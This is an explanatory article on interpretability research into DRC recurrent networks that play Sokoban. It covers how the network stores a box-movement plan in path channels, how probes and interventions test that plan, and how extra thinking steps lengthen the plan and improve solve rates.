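# Plan pruning and extra thinking time in recurrent Sokoban-playing agents

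## What is the Sokoban agent and how does it compute?

Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) is a recurrent neural network architecture, best known for playing the box-pushing puzzle game Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Their network had no search routine and no built-in copy of the game's rules, yet it behaved like a planner in some ways, particularly in solving more levels when given extra computation before its first move.

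Guez and colleagues measured only the agent's behaviour. Two later groups trained their own copies and studied the network's internals. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Bush, Chung and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, published *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Both groups report that they can read the agent's future moves from the network's activations. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a follow-up on the FAR.AI network, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe how the weights lengthen this plan and remove parts of it that run into walls. They call the removal a form of backtracking. Whether that name fits depends on fairly fine details of the game and the network, so this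 section covers those first.

### Why a push can be final

Sokoban is a 1981 puzzle game set in a warehouse seen from above. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square ahead if the square beyond it is free. The player cannot pull boxes or push two at once. The aim is to get every box onto a target.

Here is a tiny level in text form, where # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and . a target:

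```
######
# $@.#
#    #
######
```

The box has to move two squares to the right, but the player is standing to the right of it. Pressing left now would push the box into the corner and make the level unsolvable. To get the box out, the player would have to stand to its left and push it right, or stand above it and push it down, but both of those squares are walls. The solution takes six moves: down, left, left, up, right, right.

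Sokoban players call such a position a deadlock. Cazenave and Jouandeau, in *Towards deadlock free Sokoban*, count the cornered box among the basic cases, along with two boxes side by side against a wall. A deadlocked box need not look stuck. In an example from the help pages of JSoko, a computer version of the game, a box against a wall still slides left and right, but no sequence of pushes brings it to the target. (The box in the tiny level above is also against a wall. It is saveable only because its target lies along the same wall.)

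Deadlocks are a large part of why the game is hard for computers. Cazenave and Jouandeau ran a greedy search, which always continues from the most promising position, on a standard level with 15 boxes. The search had found no solution after a million positions when it used a table of deadlocked arrangements of up to three boxes, but it needed only 623 positions when the table went up to eight boxes. *PACE* (2026), a paper on decision timing in long tasks, contrasts Sokoban with sliding-tile puzzles, where a player can always undo a mistake. Some mistakes in Sokoban are permanent, so a player has good reason to plan before pushing a box.

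### The levels and the rewards

All the agents discussed here train on Boxoban, a public collection of computer-generated levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released as *boxoban levels*. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outer ring is always wall, which leaves 8×8 squares to play on. The collection comes in three difficulties:

| Set | Levels |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 training, 100,000 validation, 1,000 test |
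| Medium | 450,000 training, 50,000 validation |
| Hard | 3,332 |

The "medium" and "hard" levels were chosen because DRC networks failed to solve them. To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC whose memory they wiped after every move. It solved about 95% of the easy levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed ten times in a row. They made the hard set in much the same way, using a full-sized DRC that kept its memory. The hard levels are therefore hard for a DRC, but may not be hard for a person or a search program. Because the medium levels were selected using a network with no memory between moves, memory and extra computation may well help more on them than on a random sample of levels.

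In the FAR.AI setup, the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for taking a box off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. An evaluation episode stops after 120 steps. In the one-box level above, the six-move solution earns 10 + 1 − 0.6 = 10.4, while the player who pushes left at the start ends with −12. Guez et al. and Bush et al. both give a step penalty of only 0.01.

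### What happens inside one move

A *step* is one move in the game, and a *tick* is one run through the whole stack of layers. The most closely studied version of DRC is DRC(3,3), where the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number of ticks per step.

The FAR.AI network receives the board as a 10×10 image in which each pixel is one tile, and the pixel's colour shows whether the tile is wall, box, target and so on. An encoder first processes the image with two convolutional layers, which have 4×4 filters and no nonlinearity between them. A convolution computes a new value for each square from a weighted sum over a small patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The encoder outputs 32 numbers for every square, which form 32 maps of the board called *channels*.

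Then come the three ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM is a standard recurrent unit that uses "gates" to control what enters and leaves its memory, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a grid and whose weights are convolutions. Each layer keeps two such grids, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, both with 32 channels. The update that Taufeeque and colleagues give has two stages. At every tick a layer first computes four weighted sums, one for each letter $q$ among $i$, $j$, $f$ and $o$:

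$$S_q = U_q * e + V_q * h_{\text{below}} + R_q * h_{\text{old}} + b_q$$

All four sums have the same three inputs: the encoded board $e$, the output $h_{\text{below}}$ of the layer below at this tick, and the layer's own output $h_{\text{old}}$ from the previous tick. The star is convolution, and training sets the kernels $U_q$, $V_q$, $R_q$ and the constant $b_q$ separately for each letter and each layer. The layer then turns the sums into gates and updates its two grids:

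$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \tanh(S_i), \quad j = \sigma(S_j), \quad f = \sigma(S_f), \quad o = \tanh(S_o)\\
c_{\text{new}} &= f \odot c_{\text{old}} + i \odot j\\
h_{\text{new}} &= o \odot \tanh(c_{\text{new}})
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two grids entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps a number to the range 0 to 1, and tanh maps it to the range −1 to 1.

The grid $i$ holds new content for the memory, and $j$ sets how much of it gets in. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old cell state survives. The output gate $o$ scales what leaves the cell as $h$, which is what other layers and later ticks receive. In the original DRC the output gate used $\sigma$, so it could only turn the signal up or down. FAR.AI's version uses tanh, so its output gate can also flip the sign. That detail becomes important later, because negative activations at walls are what starts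 the pruning. (The letters differ too: in the 2019 paper $i$ is the input gate, the role $j$ has here.)

Not all of this machinery earns its keep. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced one component at a time with its average value at the first tick of every step. Doing this to the forget gate lowered performance by 2.66%, and doing it to the cell state lowered it by 21.28%. Doing it to $i$, $j$, $o$ or $h$ left the agent unable to solve a single level. For most purposes, then, they treat the old cell state as a constant $\mu$ and simplify the update to

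$$h_{\text{new}} \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j).$$

What the network carries from one tick to the next travels mainly through $h$ and the convolutions that read it.

Within each tick, the layers run in order from first to third. The first layer has no layer below it, so it takes the third layer's output from the previous tick, which Guez and colleagues call the top-down skip connection. The three layers have different weights, but each reuses its own weights at every tick. With three layers and three ticks, the agent runs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move, and the hidden state then carries over to the next move.

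Pool-and-inject is one more route for information. For each channel of a layer's output, the network takes the average and the maximum over the whole board, combines these numbers using a linear map, and copies the result to every square as an extra input at the next tick. Another input marks the edge of the board. When Guez and colleagues removed pool-and-inject, the network learned more slowly at first but reached the same final performance. Removing the top-down connection made results more variable and slightly worse.

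After the third tick, the network flattens the last layer's hidden state (10×10×32 = 3,200 numbers) and feeds it to a fully connected layer of 256 units. The policy head uses that layer's output to score each possible action, and the value head uses it to estimate how much reward is still to come. This read-out stage holds about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights, which leaves fewer than half a million for the encoder and the recurrent core, where any planning would have to happen.

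### How far information travels

The convolutions inside the ConvLSTM layers use 3×3 kernels. For a single channel, the value at square $(x,y)$ after one such convolution is

$$(W * h)_{x,y} = \sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{b=-1}^{1} W_{a,b}\,h_{x+a,\,y+b}.$$

The sum includes only the square itself and its eight neighbours. Information in $h$ from two squares away can reach a neighbour in one convolution and the square itself in a second. After $k$ convolutions in a row, a signal has moved at most $k$ squares.

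That limits how far a signal can travel in each step. A signal that stays within one layer, passing from the layer's hidden state at one tick to its hidden state at the next, can move one square per tick, or three per step. A signal that climbs through all three layers can move three squares per tick, or nine per step. If the network built an 18-square route for a box one square at a time from one end, it would take six steps at the slower rate and two at the faster one. Building from both ends would halve the time.

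There are two exceptions. The first is the encoder. Taufeeque and colleagues combined its filters with the first gate convolution and got a 9×9 kernel, so tiles about four squares away have an immediate influence. The second is pool-and-inject, which reaches the whole board in one tick. It uses only averages and maximums, so it can signal that a channel is active somewhere but not on which square.

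### Training without a model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to earn a reward. A *model-based* agent, such as DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero, has an explicit way to predict how moves will change the game, and uses it to try out moves before making them. A *model-free* agent has no such component and instead maps what it has observed to an action. Training adjusts this mapping.

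DRC is model-free. It trains with an actor-critic method called IMPALA, in which the policy head is the actor and the value head the critic. Leaving out some corrections, the policy's weights $\theta$ move in the direction

$$(g_t - v_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the reward that followed move $a_t$, $v_t$ is the critic's estimate beforehand, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the move. If things went better than the estimate, the move becomes more likely in similar situations. If they went worse, it becomes less likely. The network never receives a solution to copy, and no term in the training objective mentions plans.

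Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.97. A bonus of 10 that lies 30 steps ahead, the median solution length on the unfiltered training levels, is therefore worth about 4 now. Delaying it by one more step lowers that value by about 0.12, slightly more than the 0.1 step penalty. Discounting thus gives the agent a reason to finish quickly even with the smaller step penalty of 0.01.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues found that DRC(3,3) outperformed agents with planning built in. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. I2A, which predicts future frames with a learned model, solved 84% in their setup (its creators had reported 90% under somewhat different conditions). A value iteration network, whose wiring imitates a classical planning algorithm, solved 56%. A large feed-forward ResNet solved 96%, so recurrence clearly did not account for all of DRC(3,3)'s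 success.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour and deliberately left its internal workings out of the definition. They looked for three signs: generalising to new levels, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. DRC did well on all three, but Bush and colleagues point out that a mechanism other than planning could produce the same behaviour.

### Probes, interventions and F1 scores

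Both later groups use linear probes to study the agent's internal computation. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. The researchers let the trained agent play, record its activations, and label every square with what later happened there, such as the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off that square, or "never" if it doesn't. They then fit the probe to predict these labels, without changing the network.

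Bush and colleagues' smallest probes take $g$, the 32 cell-state numbers at one square of one layer, and compute a score $l_k = w_k \cdot g$ for each of five classes: up, down, left, right and never. That is 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban. As a check, they fit the same kind of probe to the raw board. If the probe does much better on the activations, the network has computed something that the probe could not compute from the board by itself. FAR.AI's probes are a little bigger, with 192 inputs per square from $h$ and $c$ in all three layers.

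A good probe shows that information is present. It does not show that the network uses it. For that the researchers need an *intervention*: they change the activations while the agent is playing and check whether its behaviour changes to match. If a probe with weight vector $p$ gives the score $p \cdot h$ for "up" at some square, Taufeeque and colleagues edit the activations to

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h\cdot p).$$

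This is the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$, and it does nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. Bush and colleagues use a cruder edit, adding the probe's vector to the activations. In both cases, the researchers check whether the agent then follows the edited plan. Researchers can also change weights, for example by deleting a kernel.

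Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade probes, because boxes never cross most squares. Take a board with 64 playable squares where the agent will push boxes off six of them. A useless probe that always answers "never" is right on 58 squares, or 91%. The F1 score avoids this by combining *precision*, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of the real cases that it finds:

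$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If a probe marks five squares and four of them are among the six real pushes, its precision is 80%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 73%. The useless probe finds no pushes, so its F1 for pushes is 0. Bush and colleagues report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five classes so that the "never" class cannot dominate the result.

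The two groups' F1 scores are not directly comparable. FAR.AI tested its probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Bush and colleagues tested theirs on unfiltered levels.

### The two trained agents

The architecture is nearly the same in both cases, but the setups differ in ways that matter for later comparisons.

| | FAR.AI agent | Bush and colleagues' agent |
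|---|---|---|
| Input | 10×10 colour image, outer walls included | 8×8 grid of symbols, seven possible states per square |
| Actions | up, down, left, right | the same four, plus staying still |
| Cost per step | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Training | 2.003 billion steps | 250 million steps |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 99.3% | 97.3% |

The FAR.AI agent also solves 76.6% of medium validation levels. This figure is more informative than its 99.3% on unfiltered levels, where it had little room left to improve. Between one and two billion training steps, its score rose from 70.4% to 76.6% on medium levels, but only from 99.2% to 99.3% on unfiltered ones. The gap between architectures is also much wider on medium levels. FAR.AI's ResNet, which has more than twice as many weights, ended at 97.9% on unfiltered levels and 59.4% on medium levels. Both networks trained only on unfiltered levels. When Guez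 and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) directly on medium levels, it solved 91.5% of them after a billion steps.

The 2019 paper lists about 2.04 million parameters for DRC(3,3), while FAR.AI's version has 1.29 million. Taufeeque and colleagues asked the original team, who confirmed that the two networks are comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typos.

The two groups overlap, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author in both. But they trained separate networks with different inputs and very different amounts of practice, so a finding that appears in both is unlikely to be a quirk of one training run. The extra action, standing still, matters most for the question of walking in circles. It lets Bush and colleagues' agent wait, while the FAR.AI agent lacks it and loses 0.1 reward with every step.

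## Where does the agent store its plan?

Both research groups looked for the plan one square at a time. A move in Sokoban affects only the squares near the agent, so a network could plausibly keep its plan as a map, with the activations at each square encoding what will happen there.

To test this, Bush and colleagues gave every square two labels. One records whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction. The other records whether the agent will push a box off the square again and, if so, in which direction. Tracking how the agent enters and how a box leaves suits the game because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square. When Bush and colleagues instead tracked how the agent leaves and how a box arrives, their smallest probes did somewhat worse.

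They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. These are the macro F1 scores for probes that see a single square:

| Probe input | How the agent enters | How a box leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 80% | 87% |
| Layer 2 | 86% | 93% |
| Layer 3 | 85% | 87% |
| Raw board | 23% | 25% |

The raw-board comparison is a bit unfair, since one square of the board shows only what is standing on it. A probe given a 3×3 patch of the raw board reaches 52% for boxes. At layer 2, using a 3×3 patch instead of a single square raises the score only from 93% to 95%. So the network computes something that isn't visible on the board, and it stores most of the information about a square at that square.

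Bush and colleagues also tested a rival idea, that the network stores a timed list of actions such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a whole layer at once to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as the single-square probes, but did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The network might hold such a list in a form that a linear probe can't read, but the evidence for the map is much stronger.

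Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI repeated the probing on hard levels, where a greedy player gets stuck. They report an F1 of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happen, though this figure doesn't count moves it predicts wrongly. Their agent label is how the agent *leaves* a square, the version Bush and colleagues found harder to read. This may explain part of the lower agent score.

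A map of box directions leaves out which box to push first and how the agent walks from one box to the next, so it is not quite a complete plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes for the next box to move and the next target to fill, which reached F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3%.

A good probe score can't show that DRC *stores* a plan, because a network that recomputes its plan at every step can score about as well. FAR.AI's ResNet has no memory between moves, so it must work out its whole plan again each time. Yet a probe on its activations predicts box directions with an F1 of 84.5% on medium levels.

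### Path channels

A probe combines many activations using learned weights, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that a single channel often worked about as well. For predicting whether the agent's next move is left, one channel of the last layer had an F1 of 85.1%, compared with 85.0% for a probe on all the channels. For right, the scores were 91.7% and 92.2%.

In the follow-up paper, Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state $h$ by hand (32 in each of three layers) and sorted them into groups:

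| Group | What a strong activation means | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | a box will move from this square in the channel's direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | the agent will move from this square in the channel's direction | 10 |
| Combined path | a mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | the agent's next move, marked at its own square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | the agent's next move, copied to every square | 4 |
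| Entity | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | no pattern found | 21 |

The first three groups are the *path channels*, 59 in all. The other 37 mostly hold short-lived information.

Here is a small level, with the same symbols as before, in which the agent has to push a box down twice and then right twice:

```
 board      box channels   agent channels

######        ######         ######
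# @  #        #    #         # D  #
# $  #        # D  #         # D  #
#    #        # D  #         #DL  #
#   .#        # RR #         #RR  #
######        ######         ######
```

The letters D, L and R mark squares where the down, left and right channels are active. The down channel is active on the box's starting square and on the square below it, so the box moves down twice. On the next square only the right channel is active, so the box turns. After two pushes to the right it reaches the target, where no channel is active.

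The agent's route is longer than the box's. After the second push, the agent is above the box and has to walk left and then down to reach its left side before pushing right. The agent channels contain this detour and the box channels don't. Apart from the detour, the agent's letters are the box's letters moved back one square, because the agent always pushes from behind. Taufeeque and colleagues found weights that do this copying. For example, the pattern in a box-down channel is copied into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square.

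The example is simpler than the real network, which has several channels for each direction. Many channels are offset from the board by one or two squares, and in some of them a strongly *negative* activation marks the path. FAR.AI corrected for the offsets before reading the channels.

To check the hand-made labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activation from the current board and the agent's later moves. For box-movement channels, predicted and actual activations had an average correlation of 66%. This fell to 21% when they used only the current board, so these channels mostly reflect the agent's later moves. The unlabelled channels show a similar drop, from 40% to 16%, so they probably carry some of the plan too, in a form that nobody has worked out.

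The layout also appears in other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starts and automatically labelled their channels by how well each one predicted future moves. Across all five networks, the method found an average of about 27 box-movement and 7 agent-movement channels per network. The method is rough, since it counted 31 and 7 in the original network, while a hand count found 20 and 10.

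### How two boxes can share a square

A map with one arrow per square can't record both pushes when two boxes have to cross the same square at different times. The probe labels avoid this problem by recording only the next push. The network solves it better by using separate channels for the near and the distant future.

*Short-term* channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and *long-term* channels predict those about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term.

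Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from the same square. Before the first push, the short-term right channel and a long-term down channel are active at that square, while the short-term down channel is off. After the first push, the short-term right channel switches off, and the down move transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term down channel.

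Taufeeque and colleagues traced this handover to the $j$ gate, which sets how much new content enters a channel's memory. They name channels by layer and number, counting from zero, so L0H9 is channel 9 in the first layer's hidden state. While L0H9, a short-term right channel, is active, it makes a large negative contribution to the sum $S_j$ of the short-term down channel, L1H17. This keeps $j = \sigma(S_j)$ near zero, so almost nothing enters L1H17's memory, even though the long-term down channel L0H14 sends it a signal throughout. When L0H9 switches off, $j$ rises and the signal gets through.

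In three of the four directions the long-term activation fades after the handover. In the up direction it stays on.

### How the plan becomes a move

At each step the network must pick one move from the whole map. The four grid-next-action channels isolate this move by copying the agent-movement channels and cancelling everything except the move at the agent's current square. The network then takes each channel's maximum over the board and copies it to every square of the matching pooled-next-action channel. The final read-out stage uses those pooled channels to choose the action.

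This is also the only place where Taufeeque and colleagues found the forget gate important. It lets the signal for the next move build up over the ticks.

### Changing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues say that a network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network and editing the plan changes the agent's moves to match. The probe scores are evidence for the first condition.

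For the second, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long route. In *agent-shortcut* levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In *box-shortcut* levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. They drew 25 levels of each kind, then rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each level, or 200 levels per kind. Without interference, the agent takes the short route.

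At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the cell state at squares along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. They counted the intervention as successful only when the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from random, untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

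| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-shortcut, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent-shortcut, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box-shortcut, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box-shortcut, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well. In agent-shortcut levels, their results had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across the five probes, so at least one must have worked on a large share of the levels. Perhaps almost any large disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it. When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors and added only the direction vectors, success fell much further in agent-shortcut levels than in box-shortcut levels. Much of the 98.8% success rate therefore comes from blocking the short route. The box result at layer 3, 80.6% against 4.1%,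 is better evidence that the network uses the plan.

Interventions can also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. The agent pushes the near box straight onto the near target, which seals the corridor, and it solves none of these levels unless it gets extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues got it to solve some of them by adding a single arrow that directed either the agent into the corridor or the near box out of the way.

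At layer 2, the agent's arrow worked well, while the box's arrow did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box's arrow worked much better than the agent's. A probe can read the plan from every layer, but the layers evidently don't all use it in the same way.

### Tests on harder levels

These levels were all hand-made and fairly simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a stricter test, trying to redirect single moves during play on hard Boxoban levels. The box probe succeeded in 49.3% of about 24,000 attempts and the agent probe in only 7.1%. Probes for the next box and the next target succeeded in 5.5% and 4.6%.

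Some of the failures may be sensible, because the agent tended to ignore edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious deadlock. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated a "best-case" score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing a deadlock. It was 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe. These higher scores are only weak evidence that deadlocks explain the failures, since three independent tries that each work 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success 87% of the time.

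In the follow-up paper, Taufeeque and colleagues edited path channels directly, using 10,000 moments of play. They also counted a success if they could get the agent to take any alternative move, so the fair comparison is with the probes' best-case scores:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
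| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Grid-next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Pooled-next-action channels | 99.7% |

For boxes, the channels are barely better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own movement, the improvement is large. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes had put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. They attribute the remaining gap between 53.2% and 86.3% to moments when the agent is pushing a box, which the test included even though the agent-movement channels have no influence then.

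The channels with near-perfect scores at the bottom hold only the next move and feed almost directly into the output, so editing them is weak evidence about a plan that stretches 50 steps ahead.

An edited plan often doesn't last. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to steer the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it, but switched to a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped. They say this usually happens when they impose a poor plan. One possible cause is that they edited only the square where the box or agent stood at the time, so the rest of the map still contained conflicting information.

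### Erasing the plan

The problem with the ResNet also applies to these edits: changing the activations would change the agent's moves even if it rebuilt its plan at every step. To find out whether DRC remembers its plan, researchers have to remove its memory.

FAR.AI's preliminary gate ablations suggest that $h$ is the main carrier of information from one step to the next. This is consistent with Bush and colleagues being able to read the plan from the cell state, because each layer computes $h$ from its cell state within the same tick, and Taufeeque and colleagues say that the two look very similar.

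The agent solved no levels when the hidden state $h$ was replaced with its average, but this may only mean that the change broke the network. $h$ carries the output of every layer, so replacing it could damage much more than the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried a gentler intervention on medium levels. They picked a set of channels, set their carried-over values to zero, and recomputed them from the previous observation alone. These channels then held fairly normal activations but lost anything stored from earlier steps. All other channels kept their memory.

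| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels picked at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The middle row controls for the number of channels erased, since erasing 59 would probably do more damage than erasing 37 regardless of what they contained. When the numbers are equal, erasing path channels still does about four times as much harm as erasing other channels.

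This is the best evidence that the agent stores its plan and relies on it later. Losing the old values would hardly matter if the agent could rebuild everything it needed from the current board. The drop is far from total, though, so the agent must solve some levels with little help from an old plan. That fits with Guez and colleagues' finding that a DRC still solved most easy levels when its memory was wiped. The 10.5% drop also shows that the other channels carry useful information between steps.

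### Why this route and not another?

All these tests start with a route already in the network. They show that the route drives the agent's moves, but they can't show how it formed.

Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as producing several full or partial plans, evaluating their outcomes and picking the best. They found levels where the box probe first showed one route and later another, but no evidence that the network held two plans at once and compared their values.

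They looked for such values with another probe, trained to predict the critic's estimate of future reward. The probe explained at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate when given a whole layer, and between 41.0% and 79.2% when given one square at a time. They saw no pattern that looked like separate scores for separate routes, and suspected that the whole-layer probe was just counting the squares the agent still had to cross. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC(3,3) does not search in this sense.

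Bush and colleagues, by contrast, take changes in the decoded plans as a sign that the network evaluates them. During the first few steps, the network replaced short routes that wouldn't work with longer ones that would, though the evidence consists of selected examples.

The FAR.AI team has since moved closer to that view. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say they have identified "sort of a value function", meaning a competition between directions at the same square. But they can't always predict which direction will win. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes the network's route, and they can't find the reason.

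## What does extra thinking time change?

Holding the game still while the network keeps computing is one way to see how a route forms. Guez and colleagues tried this in 2019, and both later groups repeated it on their own agents.

### How the pause works

At the start of a level, the network receives the first observation, runs its three ticks and picks a move. The researchers discard that move, so the board doesn't change, and feed the network the same observation again. The hidden state carries over, so the next three ticks continue from where the last three stopped. Each round is a *thinking step*. After a set number of them, the agent plays normally.

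Write $T$ for one tick with the first observation as input, and $s_0$ for the network's starting state. When the agent makes its first real move after $k$ thinking steps, the network's state is

$$s = T^{\,3(k+1)}(s_0),$$

where the exponent is the number of ticks. That is three ticks with no thinking steps and 21 with six. The weights stay the same and no new information comes in, so any difference in play must come from the repeated computation.

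Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, with pauses of up to ten steps. The solve rate rose by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, which has no grid-shaped memory, showed no such improvement.

Taufeeque and colleagues report a gain of 4.7% on medium levels from six thinking steps, and a slight drop beyond 16. They presumably mean percentage points, which would raise their agent's success rate from 76.6% to about 81% and solve about a fifth of the levels it used to fail. They word the six-step result as if it came from the 2019 paper, but Guez and colleagues describe a gain of about 5% and a longest pause of ten steps. The 4.7% is more likely FAR.AI's own measurement. The two results don't conflict, since they come from different networks.

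These gains in solve rate are net of losses, because a pause can also make the agent fail a level it would otherwise have solved.

### The first box goes in too early

Taufeeque and colleagues looked at levels that their agent solved with six thinking steps but not with none. Without the thinking steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early, and much earlier than it did on an average level. Filling a target earns an immediate reward, but the box may then block the way to another target. With the thinking steps, the agent waited longer before placing its first box.

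It isn't clear whether the step count includes the thinking steps. If it does, a six-step pause could account for a four-step delay without any change of plan. A result from a smaller network, DRC(1,1), makes this explanation less likely. With thinking steps, that agent placed its first three boxes later but its fourth box earlier, whereas counting the thinking steps alone would have made all four later.

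Taufeeque and colleagues point out that even without extra thinking time, the agent takes more than six steps on average to place its first box, so the network already has some computing time as it walks to the box. They take this as a sign that extra thinking time helps the network form a more complete solution, as well as delaying bad moves. The argument may be weaker for the levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking time, because it places the first box unusually early in them.

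The length of the solution matters too. Levels that the agent first solves after a longer pause have longer optimal solutions on average.

### The plan gets longer and more accurate

Taufeeque and colleagues used FAR.AI's box probe to measure the length of the network's plan after each thinking step in two ways. They counted all squares where the probe predicts a push, and they also followed the predicted directions from each box and added up the lengths of the resulting chains. Both measures grow over the thinking steps, and so does the F1 score. The plan also improves from tick to tick within a step.

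The two lengths aren't quite equivalent, because a piece of route that the network builds backwards from a target adds to the first length immediately but to the second only once it joins a chain that starts at a box.

Bush and colleagues found the same improvement in their agent. They held it still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and read its plan at each of the 15 ticks. Macro F1 rose for both the agent's moves and the boxes' moves in all three layers.

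The F1 score measures agreement between the plan and what the agent later does, although both groups describe a rising F1 as a better plan. An agent that faithfully followed a hopeless plan would score well. The rising F1 shows that the plan is settling, and the higher solve rate is separate evidence that the agent often settles on a good one.

### A corridor that the first push can block

Bush and colleagues also tested pauses on corridor levels, similar to those they got the agent to solve by adding a single arrow. Here is a simplified one:

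```
############
#   ########
# @$.    $.#
#   ########
#   ########
############
```

If the agent moves right, it fills the near target but blocks the corridor. It should instead go around, push the first box down, walk through the corridor, push the second box onto its target, and then come back for the first.

The researchers made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths and gave the agent between zero and five thinking steps. This is how long a pause it needed to solve at least half of each set:

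| Corridor length | Thinking steps | Ticks before the first move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 14 | 3 | 12 |

(Bush and colleagues write 4 instead of 6 in one place, but their set had no corridors of that length.)

They also show how the plan develops in five of the 14-square corridors. After three ticks, the agent plans to walk straight into the near box and push it onto the target. Over the next few steps, a planned path grows backwards from the box at the far end. When this path reaches the mouth of the corridor, the start of the plan changes so that the agent pushes the near box out of the way.

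In the table, a corridor four squares longer takes three more ticks. This rough speed is close to that of a signal that stays within one layer, but whole thinking steps are too coarse to give a precise figure.

### Three levels, three outcomes

Taufeeque and colleagues describe three medium levels that their agent played with and without six thinking steps. They named the boxes A to D and the matching targets a to d, so that the best solution fills the targets in alphabetical order.

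The agent solves the first level only when it gets extra thinking time. Without it, the agent first pushes C one square to the right. Then, while trying to push A to its target, it blocks B's way to b, which makes the level unsolvable. With the extra time, it starts with A, which leaves room for B and then C.

The agent solves the second level either way, but the pause makes it faster. Without the pause, the agent wanders up and down the board several times before it pushes anything. With it, the agent goes directly to box A. So thinking time can help even when there is no fatal mistake to avoid. (The wandering may itself have given the network time to compute.)

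In the third level, extra thinking time makes the agent slower. Without it, the agent first pushes box C part of the way, then puts A and B on their targets, and finishes C and D on its way back down. After thinking, it starts with B instead and has to go back for A before it can deal with C and D. Taufeeque and colleagues call this return trip backtracking, meaning that the agent walks back, which isn't evidence of whether it backtracks within its plan.

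These three levels were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. The third does show that the agent's plan after extra thinking can be worse than its first one.

### When more time stops helping

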